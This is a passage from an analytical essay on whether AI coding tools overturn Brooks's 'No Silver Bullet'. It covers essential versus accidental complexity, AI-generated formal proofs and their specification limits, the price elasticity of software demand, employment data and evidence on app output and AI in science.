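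The extra lines must therefore be worth less, on average, than the lines people wrote in 2024. AI systems can write longer code for the same function, and an agent may rewrite a routine that a person would have reused. Because agents make code quicker to write, it also makes sense to write a script to answer a single question, or a second version of a program to see which runs faster. These may be useful, but in 2024 they were not worth an engineer's time. The count also leaves out the cost of running the models.

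The real gain can still be large. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. That is a large effect, though far less than 45-fold. It doesn't measure programmer productivity, because progress also depends on computing power and research ideas. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

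### Machine-checked proofs

Brooks expected little from program verification, partly because the proofs took so much labour. A standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Proving that its code matches its specification took about 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A fuzz test can try a billion inputs and still miss one that causes a crash, whereas a proof covers every permitted input.

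EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 test programs, that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without crashing, misusing memory or failing a check that programmers had written into it. In some cases Claude first had to fix a bug that made this untrue.

Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, for a single project. A person who wrote 100,000 lines a year would need 10,000 years to produce as much. Nobody has to read those lines. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that AI suits this work because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the AI system has to try again. A false step wastes some computing time but can't end up in the finished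 proof.

Brooks's view of the labour of writing proofs is therefore out of date. It is less clear whether verification saves labour on software as a whole. The 123 libraries were already in use, so the proofs were extra work that added security. Kleppmann expects the saving to come from review, because people wouldn't need to inspect AI-written code that comes with a proof. If review is the bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found, that saving could be large, but the proofs would have to show more than that the code doesn't crash.

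Brooks's other objection, that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, still holds. A payroll program that wrongly pays everyone nothing could still be proved never to crash. Anthropic and Theorem could cover so many libraries partly because "does not crash" means the same thing for all of them, and because the fuzz tests already existed. Nobody had to write down what each library should compute, whereas the seL4 proof compares the code with a full description of what it should do.

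The proofs also cover only single-threaded test programs, compiled for a type of processor called RISC-V and running on a mathematical model of that processor and of the Linux operating system. If the model is wrong somewhere, the proofs could miss a real crash. They don't cover code that the test programs never call.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that proofs have become so much easier to produce that writing specifications is now the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells such expertise, but their examples are concrete. In one, an AI system had to formalize the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the formal claim is vacuously true, and a checker will accept a proof of it. Similarly, a faulty program can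 be proved correct if its specification excludes the cases the program gets wrong.

A formal description can also fail to match the program. When researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement, it produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus nevertheless think the method is excellent for finding bugs. They cite Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code team and got 16 bug-fixing pull requests by asking Claude to formalise part of the company's software.

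### Whether requirements and design remain human work

In *The Specification Paradox*, Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue that better code generation makes people's specifications more important. Requirements come out of negotiation between people who want different things. An experienced developer notices when two requirements conflict and asks about it, while an AI system may write a plausible program from them anyway. It may also repeat one misinterpretation in the code, tests and documentation, so that they all agree.

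Their evidence doesn't entirely support their conclusion. They cite an experiment on regulatory compliance in which GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41% to 81% when it received whole paragraphs instead of isolated sentences. The system needed more context, but somebody could simply supply it as text. An agent can also ask questions, if its developers and users allow it to.

De La Cruz (2026) studied talks, essays and posts by prominent AI researchers and engineers alongside the academic literature. His paper, *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, concludes that engineers will write less code and spend more time stating what they want, supervising agents and checking the results. He bases this partly on accountability. If a payroll program underpays 200 people, the firm is responsible whether a person or an AI chose the rule. That is a good reason to have a person approve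 the rule, but it doesn't show that a person has to come up with it.

By contrast, Cao (2026) argues in *Agentic Software* that agents take over decisions as well as coding. People can keep only so much of a complex system in mind, while the capacity of AI models grows with the computing power used to train them. Cao therefore expects people to state the result they want and judge what comes back, while the agent works out everything in between. But he also reports results from EvoClaw, a benchmark in which agents have to keep developing a program. Scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% on EvoClaw, because early mistakes damaged later work. Cao considers this a temporary limitation of current systems.

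Both camps leave people to choose the goal and judge the outcome. They disagree about the many decisions in between, such as whether to count calendar days or working days.

Liang models the human effort those decisions require. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. People therefore have to check its work at intervals, and a task twice as long needs about twice as many checks. Liang concludes that better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but that total effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task.

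The reduction can be very large, however. In one of Liang's simulations, human effort per decision falls from 1.05 units to 0.15 when the agent can infer 90% of what the person wants, and to 0.06 when it can infer 99%. Effort therefore falls about 17-fold even in a model built to explain why it remains a bottleneck. A person is needed only for decisions the agent can't predict, and these can become fewer as agents improve or learn more about the firm. Automatic checking would cut the effort further, though Liang points out that knowing whether an answer is correct doesn't reveal the correct answer.

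As of November 2026, AI systems still fell short on some work of this kind. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The productivity trials provide little evidence about design, because the developers or researchers had usually chosen and described the task before timing began. A better test would be to give agents and experienced developers the same vague client request and have the client judge what each of them decided to build.

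## Whether the line between essential and accidental is fixed

Programmers in the 1950s had to plan where every table would sit in memory, and few programmers think about it now. If such work was once essential and later became accidental, the accidental share at one date says little about how much later tools can save. Brooks's critics have argued about this since the 1980s, and several of them draw the line in a different place. (Thomas McCabe's 1976 metric called "essential complexity" is unrelated, because it measures how far a program's branches and loops depart from a few standard forms.)

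### Levels of complexity

In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, Brooks still called the division between essential and accidental complexity "absolutely central" to understanding why software is hard, and a sure guide to which problems to attack. But he added that complexity comes in levels and that people can avoid some of it. Much of it comes from the application. For example, a payroll program has many exceptions because the employment contracts do. Even that complexity may be avoidable, since Lars Sodahl, a management consultant, wrote to Brooks that most of the complexity he met came from badly run organisations, and that modelling it in an equally complex program preserved the mess.

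Brooks thought much of the remaining complexity came from the data structures, algorithms and connections between parts in the implementation. This is confusing because in 1986 he had counted algorithms and relationships among data as part of the essence, which he called "irreducible". By 1995 he said that good tools and methods could ease all four essential difficulties. So for Brooks, an essential difficulty is one that belongs to a program's concepts, including concepts that a better design could do without.

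### Harel's 1952 version

David Harel objected to the sharp separation between essential and accidental complexity in a 1992 paper, "Biting the Silver Bullet". He asked readers to imagine somebody publishing Brooks's paper in 1952. In Harel's account, programmers then mostly wrote one-person programs that would take 100 to 200 lines in a modern language, and they found these as formidable as later programmers found large systems. Over the next 25 years such programs became about ten times easier to get right, so the 1952 author would have looked foolish. Harel concluded that nobody should trust the division in 1986 either.

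Brooks replied that nobody could have made his argument in 1952, because accidental difficulties obviously took up a major part of the effort then. He also said that Harel had the history wrong. In 1952 a Univac computer was processing the US census with a complex program written by about eight people. By 1956 General Electric was running a payroll system of more than 80,000 words at an appliance plant, and by 1957 the SAGE air defence system, with 75,000 instructions, was running at 30 sites.

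The first reply fits what Backus and colleagues wrote in 1957 about planning and machine procedures. Programmers could tell the two kinds of work apart and knew which usually took longer. But the second reply weakens the first. An air defence system must have been conceptually very difficult, and by 1963 Haverty and Patrick already thought that coding took less than half the time on large military systems. Someone working on those systems could have written something close to *No Silver Bullet* more than twenty years before Brooks did.

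The imaginary author's 1952 forecast that no single tool would give a tenfold gain within ten years might have come true. High-level languages were the biggest advance of the following decade, and their gain was well below tenfold on the better measurements. But the author would still have been wrong that little accidental work was left, so Brooks's success with the same forecast is weak evidence for his estimate of the accidental share.

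Harel also argued that good diagrams improve engineers' thinking as well as their drawings. Brooks agreed that diagrams help people think, though he maintained that no single diagram could capture a whole program. His concession is significant because if a better notation helps people reach the right concepts sooner, it saves essential work, and the ceiling of 1/(1 − a) no longer limits the productivity gain.

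### Complexity that turned into order

Steve Lukasik, a trained physicist at the aerospace company Northrop, made a more basic objection in a letter to Brooks. "Yesterday's complexity is tomorrow's order," he wrote. The motion of molecules in a gas looks complicated, yet physicists found simple laws for the gas's pressure and temperature. Lukasik granted that such laws might never be found for software, but he thought Brooks had to explain why not.

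Brooks admitted that he had not done the analysis this called for. He answered briefly that a gas law describes molecules statistically, whereas a programmer has to specify every detail exactly. A payroll program, for example, has to pay each employee the right amount, not just the right amount on average. A single general rule could still cover many details, but Brooks thought it very unlikely that one would cover rules made by many people without coordination.

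That is convincing for tax forms, but less so for the parts of a program that programmers design themselves. Parsing, which means working out the structure of a line of code, once needed a new design for each language. Then researchers developed a theory of grammars, and programs can now generate a parser from a list of grammar rules. Somebody still has to decide what the language should look like, but the theory replaced much of the complexity of implementing that decision with general rules.

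According to *There Is a Silver Bullet* (Cox, 1990), astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe needed more and more epicycles (circles upon circles) to describe how the planets moved, about 90 by the sixteenth century. Cox imagined one of them writing a despairing article called "No Silver Bullet: Essence and Accidents of Astrophysics". Their difficulty came from putting the earth at the centre, and a faster way of calculating epicycles would not have removed it.

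Cox thought the mistake in software was the belief that programmers should build everything from first principles. He wanted them to buy components, much as a plumber installs a thermostat without knowing how to make one. He also compared software to gunsmithing, where interchangeable parts at first cost far more than parts filed to fit, and it took customers nearly 50 years to get the change they wanted. Cox had a commercial interest, since his company sold software components, but he was frank about how hard they had been to design, document and market.

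The astronomical analogy is weak because planets follow a law that people can discover, and payroll rules don't. The plumbing analogy is better. Making thermostats is a thermostat maker's whole job but isn't part of a plumber's, so whether a difficulty is essential may depend on whose job one is describing.

### Only what the user needs

*Out of the Tar Pit* (Moseley and Marks, 2006) kept Brooks's two terms but defined them more strictly. Essential complexity is inherent in the problem as the users see it, so something they have never heard of, such as a loop counter, can't be essential. Everything else is accidental, including anything the developers could avoid if they had unlimited computing speed and a perfect general-purpose language. A difficulty isn't essential if there is any possible way to satisfy the users without dealing with it.

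They applied this mainly to state, meaning data that a program stores and may later change. They considered it the largest remaining cause of complexity, because each extra yes-or-no value doubles the number of conditions a program can be in, and a test in one condition shows nothing about the others. Their rule is that a program must store what users enter if it may need it again, and can recalculate everything else. Applied to payroll, it gives this:

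| Data | Where it comes from | Is storing it essential? |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | A user enters them | Yes |
| Net pay on the payslip | Calculated, for display only | No |
| Annual salary, which users can edit | Twelve times the monthly salary, so an edit simply changes that | No |
| Saved result of a slow tax calculation | Calculated, and users never asked for it | No |

Employees want to know their net pay, so the net pay itself is essential. Only the stored copy is accidental, and it can cause errors if somebody corrects the hours and the program doesn't update the copy. But a program can recalculate last March's pay only if it has kept last March's tax rates, and if a clerk overrode the result by hand, the amount actually paid is new input.

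Moseley and Marks also class the order in which a program does things as accidental. A programmer who writes three unrelated calculations has to put them in some order, and a reader then has to work out that the order doesn't matter.

"Out of the Tar Pit" accepts that real programs need some accidental complexity, usually for speed. Sometimes it is also the natural way to express an idea. In a game, a program could recalculate the position of a computer-controlled opponent from every move since the start, but storing the position is simpler. The paper recommends keeping such parts separate, so that the program would still give correct results without them, however slowly. Programmers can therefore test whether a part is accidental by removing it. If a payroll program stores a tax calculation and every payslip stays the same without the stored result, storing it was accidental.

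Moseley and Marks discuss a weak spot in the definition. Users can state a requirement precisely, such as a timetable with the fewest possible clashes, without giving any method for meeting it, so somebody has to find an algorithm. Moseley and Marks lean towards calling that work accidental, though they concede that the boundary is less clear in such cases. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (Mens, 2016) suggests almost the reverse, that the essential part corresponds to the computing time and memory a problem requires. Moseley and Marks regard time and memory as irrelevant, because a program of a few simple lines can take an enormous time to run.

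Brooks thought the accidental share was half or less, while Moseley and Marks believed that much of the complexity in large systems was accidental. Neither side measured anything, and part of their disagreement is only about definitions. An elaborate data structure that users never see is essential by Brooks's 1986 definition and accidental by theirs, so both estimates could be right about the same program.

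### Luu's evidence from after 1986

Luu (2020), in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, argues from a programmer's experience that enormous accidental complexity remained after 1986, and that Brooks dismissed whole classes of tools just before they improved. Brooks thought languages had already delivered their main gains, but scripting languages and languages that manage memory automatically then took over most programming. Brooks also doubted that programmers could make use of much faster workstations, but slow machines were a major constraint on the team that built Windows 2000.

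That team also lacked good version control, the software that records changes and combines the work of many people. The team had 1,400 developers and about 30 million lines of code. To work on separate versions, they copied all the source code and later merged the copies by hand. On a good day the whole team could merge 100 changes, which works out to one per developer every 14 days. Luu thinks better tools for merging and testing, along with faster machines, could have made merging at least ten times faster.

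Luu also describes two ordinary jobs from 2020. One was to download and classify a large set of log files. Writing the code to parse them took minutes with modern libraries, and Luu thinks it would have taken at least an hour in 1986. The other was to query and plot a huge store of performance data. Each query used about a year of processor time but finished in minutes. Luu estimates that doing even a year's work for a 1986 desktop processor in five minutes would have taken ten Cray-2 supercomputers, and Cray may have built only 27. Luu puts the essential part of this job below 1% even with the tools of 2020, which implies a ceiling on further productivity gains of more than 100-fold.

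These figures are one person's guesses, and Luu seems to leave out the work of deciding which question to ask of the data, which may have been the hardest conceptual part of the job. The gains contradict Brooks's belief that removing all the remaining accidental work would at most double productivity. They don't contradict his forecast that no single innovation would give a tenfold gain in ten years, because they come from many innovations over 34 years.

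Luu's most important argument is about work that nobody attempted. Suppose a job in 1986 needed 10 hours of thought and 10,000 hours of struggling with the machine. Nobody would have done it, so it would not have counted in any measurement of the accidental share. A study could correctly report that half of programmers' time went on accidental work and still omit the jobs that better tools were about to make possible. The ceiling of 1/(1 − a) therefore limits the speedup only for work people already do. If better tools removed all 10,000 hours of struggle, this job would become 1,001 times faster, but that figure would exaggerate the benefit, since nobody had thought the result worth 10,010 hours.

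Luu also points out that no clear line separates libraries from languages, although Brooks expected libraries to reduce essential work and languages to reduce only accidental work. Associative arrays, for example, are built into Perl but are part of the standard library in C++, and they spare the programmer the same design work in both. This is a good objection to how Brooks sorted tools, but the distinction between the two kinds of difficulty still holds, because a single tool can reduce both.

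### Memory management from the 1950s to now

Early programmers assigned each piece of data to a place in memory. If a program was too large to fit, they split it into sections that took turns in the same space. They had to plan which sections would never be needed together, and this affected the design of the whole program. Operating systems with virtual memory later took over the job of moving sections between memory and disk.

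In C, which dates from the early 1970s, a program can request memory while it runs and must release it afterwards. Suppose the payroll program loads an employee's record, prints the payslip and releases the record. If a year-end tax report still refers to that record, it may now read whatever has replaced it. If the program never releases its records, memory slowly fills up. The programmers therefore have to agree which part of the program is responsible for releasing each record, and revisit that decision when somebody adds a new report. Berry argues in *The Inevitable Pain of Software Development* that every method has a painful step like this, generally in dealing with changing requirements.

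Java, released in 1995, made a different approach common. While a program runs, a garbage collector finds records that the program can no longer reach and reuses their memory. Lisp had used one since about 1960, decades before most programmers benefited from the idea. Rust takes a third approach, in which the compiler checks rules about which part of the program owns each piece of data and works out when to release it. By 2017 it was natural for *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) to class memory errors in C as accidental, on the grounds that a safer language would have avoided them.

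Brooks would have agreed. The abstract of his 1986 paper lists fitting a program within "space and speed constraints" among the accidental tasks, and in 1995 he gave a memory allocation mistake as an example of an error in representation. By his definition, memory management was always accidental, even when it dominated the design, and all that changed was who or what did the work.

### Three ways a difficulty can disappear

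When a difficulty that looked essential goes away, there are at least three possible explanations, and they have different implications for the accidental share.

Some complexity that people classify as essential may be accidental. Seemann (2020), in *How does software development relate to reality?*, retells a story from the consultant Dan North about a project whose core requirement was to print data. Users were typing the printed figures into another system. Nobody had told them that the data could go there directly. Seemann concludes that the distinction between essential and accidental complexity is artificial, but the story shows only that clients can mistake a means for an end. When they do, an estimate of the essential share based on their stated requirements will be too high.

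The users may instead have changed the problem to suit the tool. Brooks described firms that gave up some of their own pay rules when they bought payroll packages. This saved their programmers time, but the rules had been real requirements, so a fair measure of the gain would subtract whatever the firms lost by dropping them.

Third, somebody may have built the necessary knowledge into a tool. Every good assembly programmer had needed to know how to share out three index registers, and the first Fortran compiler contained methods for doing this. Compiler writers still face the difficulty, but they deal with it once for everyone else.

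In memory management, a garbage collector contains knowledge that C programmers have to apply themselves, but it also solves a slightly easier problem. It can't tell whether the program will need a record again, so it keeps every record that the program could still reach. That takes more memory and can cause pauses, which most users accepted once memory was cheap.

### A test for essential difficulty

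Philosophers commonly define an essential property as one that a thing could not lack (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Essential vs. Accidental Properties*). A similar test works for software. A difficulty is essential relative to a stated goal if every acceptable solution must settle it, and the way it is settled affects whether the solution is acceptable. The difficulty is still essential if a library or an AI system settles it instead of a programmer.

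If the goal is to pay everyone correctly by the end of the month, managing memory is accidental. A payroll program can store employees' hours anywhere in memory, and it can free each record explicitly, use a garbage collector, or keep everything until it finishes. How long the firm must keep its pay records is essential, because the law may require several years, and a program that deleted them sooner would be unacceptable.

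Now suppose the goal is to control an aircraft with a computer that has 16,000 words of memory and must always respond within a hundredth of a second. Every acceptable solution has to fit the data into that memory and avoid long pauses, so managing memory is essential relative to this goal. If the customer can buy a larger computer, the goal changes and much of the difficulty becomes accidental again.

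The bank's file format is harder to classify. Brooks classed conformity to other people's formats as essential. *Eiger* (2022), which presents a language for writing legal regulations in executable form, counts the lack of standard data formats as accidental and places the essential difficulty in what a regulation means. The test gives different answers depending on whether the outside world is held fixed, as Brooks held it, or allowed to change, as in *Eiger*. If the goal is to pay staff through this bank next month, every solution must produce the bank's format. If the goal is only to get the money to the staff, the firm might use another bank, or the banks might agree on a standard.

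The test also avoids a restriction that Moseley and Marks had to add. An ideal world might already contain a product that solved the user's whole problem, which would make all complexity accidental, so they allowed only general-purpose tools. Under the test, the tax rules remain essential in a payroll package because its vendor had to settle them. The main drawback is that a client can make anything essential by writing it into the goal, as North's users did with their printout, so somebody still has to ask why the client wants it.

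### Whether the distinction can forecast anything

A single acceptable program that avoids a difficulty is enough to show that the difficulty is accidental. Showing that a difficulty is essential is harder, because it requires ruling out any acceptable program that avoids it, including programs that depend on tools nobody has invented. This is another form of Luu's objection to Brooks, and it means that a list of essential difficulties based on experience will probably be too long.

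Some difficulties can still be identified as essential in advance. If a contract requires the firm to count working days rather than calendar days for someone who joins mid-month, no future tool can make that distinction irrelevant. Haverty and Patrick identified one such difficulty when they predicted that high-level languages would do little to help with formulating problems. The Air Force figures that Feign published twelve years later support their prediction, since the cost of analysis didn't change.

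Knowing that work is essential isn't enough to predict how long it will take. An essential question can take a week of meetings to settle, or a few seconds if the answer is already in a document that a tool can read. Sirqueira and Faciroli expect requirements and design to remain largely human work because AI leaves essential complexity in place, but that conclusion follows only if AI systems can't do the conceptual work.

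A forecast also needs people to agree on the classification beforehand, and there is little sign that they do. Luu quotes the programmer Michael Feathers as saying that one person's essential complexity is another person's accidental complexity. *Four presumed gaps in the software engineering research community's knowledge* (2019) reports a survey of software researchers. Those who agreed with the survey's claim about complexity offered no definition of it, and few respondents distinguished between different kinds. To test the distinction more fairly, several people could classify a project's tasks against a written goal before a new tool arrives, then compare how long each task takes with and without the tool. The raters in the study by Glass and colleagues sorted tasks in a similar way, but they had no new tool to test.

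## What happens to demand when software gets cheaper to write

Luu's argument about jobs that nobody attempted in 1986 also applies to the cost of programmers' time. When software gets cheaper to write, people commission programs that weren't worth the money before. A firm whose ten programmers become twice as productive can keep five of them, deliver everything sooner, or have all ten write twice as much. If it chooses to write more, it employs as many programmers as before, despite the large productivity gain.

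### Price elasticity and the need for programmers

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity people buy rises when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% price cut raises the quantity they buy by about 1.5%.

Suppose the elasticity, written ε, is the same at every price. The quantity of software people buy is then Q = kP^(−ε), where P is the price and k reflects the size of the market. If productivity rises by a factor g and the price falls in proportion, the new price is P/g and people buy g^ε times as much. Each unit now takes only 1/g of the labour, so

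new labour / old labour = g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1)

For a doubling of productivity, g is 2:

| Elasticity | Software written | Programmers' hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | Down 29% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | Up 41% |

The price falls in proportion only if programmers' time is the whole cost of software, their pay doesn't change and sellers pass on the full saving. Suppose programming makes up half the price, and support, sales and training make up the rest. Doubling productivity then cuts the price by a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 54%, but each sale requires half as much programming time, so programmers' hours fall by 23%. The elasticity would have to exceed 2.4 for their hours to rise.

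The formula also assumes that incomes, hardware prices and everything else that affects demand stay the same. And g has to be the gain on the whole job, not on coding alone.

### Why automation can raise employment and later lower it

The elasticity of demand probably changes as a product gets cheaper. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries to explain why manufacturing jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more and then declined. At first demand was highly elastic, so automation created jobs. Later, people had most of the cloth, steel and cars they wanted, so further productivity gains reduced employment.

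Invented figures for custom payroll programs show how this can happen. Each firm needs at most one program, and buys it if its value to the firm exceeds its price.

| Programmer-months per program | Firms that buy one | Total programmer-months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 12.5 | 130 | 1,625 |
| 6.25 | 140 | 875 |

Productivity doubles at every step. The first two doublings bring in so many new customers that the total amount of programming work increases. By the third, most firms that could use a payroll program already have one, so it brings in fewer new customers.

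Software as a whole may take longer to reach that point than payroll programs do, because people keep finding new uses for it. But this is a guess, and Bessen's industries show that employment can grow for a long time and then stop growing.

### Programmers' jobs since 1970

The US Census Bureau first counted computer occupations separately in 1970. Beckhusen (2016), in *Occupations in Information Technology*, converted the later and earlier categories to a common list to produce this series:

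| Year | Workers in computer occupations | Share of the labour force |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 450,000 | 0.6% |
| 1980 | 781,000 | 0.8% |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | 1.2% |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | 2.5% |
| 2014 | 4.6 million | 2.9% |

The series starts 13 years after Fortran, so it leaves out the first move away from assembly. The number of workers still grew tenfold over the period it covers, in which high-level languages took over most of the remaining work, firms with cheaper computers switched to packaged software, and the web spread.

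The employment record shows that demand for software outgrew productivity, but not how much of that growth the tools caused. If productivity rose fivefold between 1970 and 2014 and nothing else changed, the formula gives an elasticity of 2.4, but a great deal else did change. Annual sales of personal computers went from about 40,000 in 1976 to nearly 20 million in 1990, and every new computer owner was a possible customer for software. With an elasticity of only 0.5, the same growth in jobs would need a market 23 times as large at any given price, which is quite believable.

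Programs also became much larger. Windows 2000 had about 400 times as many lines of code as the SAGE air defence system of the 1950s had instructions. Both were among the biggest programs of their time, so they aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that people used some of the productivity gain to add more features to each program.

The job counts also have problems. In 2014, only a quarter of the workers in Beckhusen's series were software developers, and another tenth were computer programmers. The rest included support staff, managers and network administrators. The categories also kept changing. Two occupations in the 1990 classification became eight in 2000, so the Census Bureau had to estimate what fraction of each old group belonged in each new one.

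The official difference between a developer and a programmer is close to Brooks's distinction. According to Beckhusen, software developers analyse what users need and design the software, while computer programmers write code from developers' specifications. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* projects that the number of programming jobs will fall 6% by 2034, from 121,200 in 2024. The Bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects 15% growth for that combined group over the same period, from 1,895,500 jobs. Developers held 1,693,800 of those jobs in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*.

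The "computer programmer" category alone is a poor guide to whether the occupation is disappearing. Beckhusen's percentages imply about 440,000 programmers in 2014, more than three times the 2024 figure. But the two counts come from different surveys, and part of the fall is probably a change in job titles.

### Why software prices are hard to measure

To estimate the elasticity properly, economists would need to know how the price of software has changed. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, estimates price indexes for packaged software, custom software and software that firms write for themselves.

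Packaged software has a market price, but each version differs from the last. If a new version costs 10% more and does more, statisticians have to judge how much of the increase pays for the new features. Custom programs are all different, and software that a firm writes for itself has no price. The bureau has relied heavily on input costs, especially programmers' pay, for both of these.

An index based purely on pay can't show a productivity gain, because it is calculated as if an hour of programming always produced the same amount of software. Suppose programmers' pay rises by 3% while a new tool makes them twice as productive. The cost of a given program falls by almost half, but the index rises by 3%. The index for packaged software is more informative, but it also reflects competition and the number of copies sold, so a falling price doesn't necessarily mean that programs take less work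 to write.

### New software since AI coding tools spread

The 17-fold rise in code output that DeepTech reported comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The study used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. It used the earlier year because many developers working at the same time as the adopters were already using AI privately.

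The estimated effect shrinks at every step towards a finished product. With all the tools combined, developers made 2.8 times as many commits (saved batches of changes), worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Agents tend to write long-winded code, which could explain some of the increase in lines of code, but not why commits rose more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to supply. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing or testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and is separate from the price elasticity. A value of 0.25 is low. At their estimated values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only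 59%. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, the limit would have the same form as the ceiling of 1/(1 − a) on the gain from removing accidental work. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. Agents did better at the middle stages than it predicted, which suggests that they are also taking over some of the later work.

Public totals have also risen. New repositories (project folders) on GitHub and merged pull requests grew along a roughly straight line from 2019 to 2024 and then sped up in early 2025. In app stores, the picture varies:

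| Marketplace | New releases a month before | New releases a month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025), after years of decline | About 60,000 |
| Chrome extensions | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 |

SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no increase. Estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower agree with the Apple figures. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) reports about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the first half of 2025.

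People haven't used much more software as a result. Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, puts the growth in App Store downloads at 2%. Demirer and colleagues found that the total ratings or downloads each month's new apps received in their first three months were flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

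They conclude that the extra apps have brought consumers little benefit, even by giving people a better choice. That seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share reaching ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps reach ten ratings than before. An app that somebody writes for their own family may also succeed with three users. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that ratings and downloads are imperfect measures of value, that people may take time to discover new apps, and that their data leave out software that firms write for internal use.

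In the elasticity model, downloads are a poor guide to demand. Many apps were already free, so cheaper programming didn't lower their price to users, and people have limited time for apps. The lower cost instead influences whoever decides whether to write the app.

### Hiring and junior staff

AI tools have not caused a general collapse in forecasts for software jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects 10% growth for developers, quality assurance analysts and testers between 2025 and 2035, down from 15% in the previous edition but still much faster than the average for all occupations. The two projections start from different years, and neither measures what AI has done.

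The evidence is less encouraging for developers starting out. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University used records from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age and occupation. By July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers held up. Firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and borrowing then became more expensive, so AI may not explain the whole fall. But the researchers found a similar age gap in other occupations where AI can do much of the work, after allowing for changes that affected a firm's entire staff.

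Cheaper software could increase the total demand for programming and still reduce the demand for beginners, if the additional work is mostly design and review. Firms often give junior staff small, well-specified tasks, which are the kind agents do best. The simple elasticity model can't produce this result because it treats all programmers' hours as interchangeable. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now but may struggle to find experienced reviewers in ten years.

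### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Scientists who reported a net time saving from AI similarly put most of that time back into research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Those who reported a net saving averaged just under seven hours a week, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

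About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also reports that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's output.

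A backlog like this can grow quickly. If a laboratory can test five hypotheses a month and AI raises the number it produces from five to seven a month, the laboratory will have 24 untested hypotheses after a year and will have run no more experiments than before. It will make more discoveries only if it picks better hypotheses to test or uses the time saved to run more tests.

An example in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* shows the difference between having an idea and knowing it is right. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 the company's Co-Scientist system, which had no access to their unpublished result, returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked the correct one first. Having that explanation earlier would have saved the team years. But Penadés recognised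 it as correct immediately only because his laboratory had already done the experiments. Anyone else would have had to test it, and perhaps the other four.

Hall notes that the surveyed scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and Google, which sells AI, took part in the research. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, though he suspected that many were worth considering. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so some of the added hypotheses may be less ambitious than the old ones. Codreanu expects faster progress where researchers can test an idea entirely on a computer, though computing power and good data can be scarce there too.

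### Reading a tool's effect from output totals

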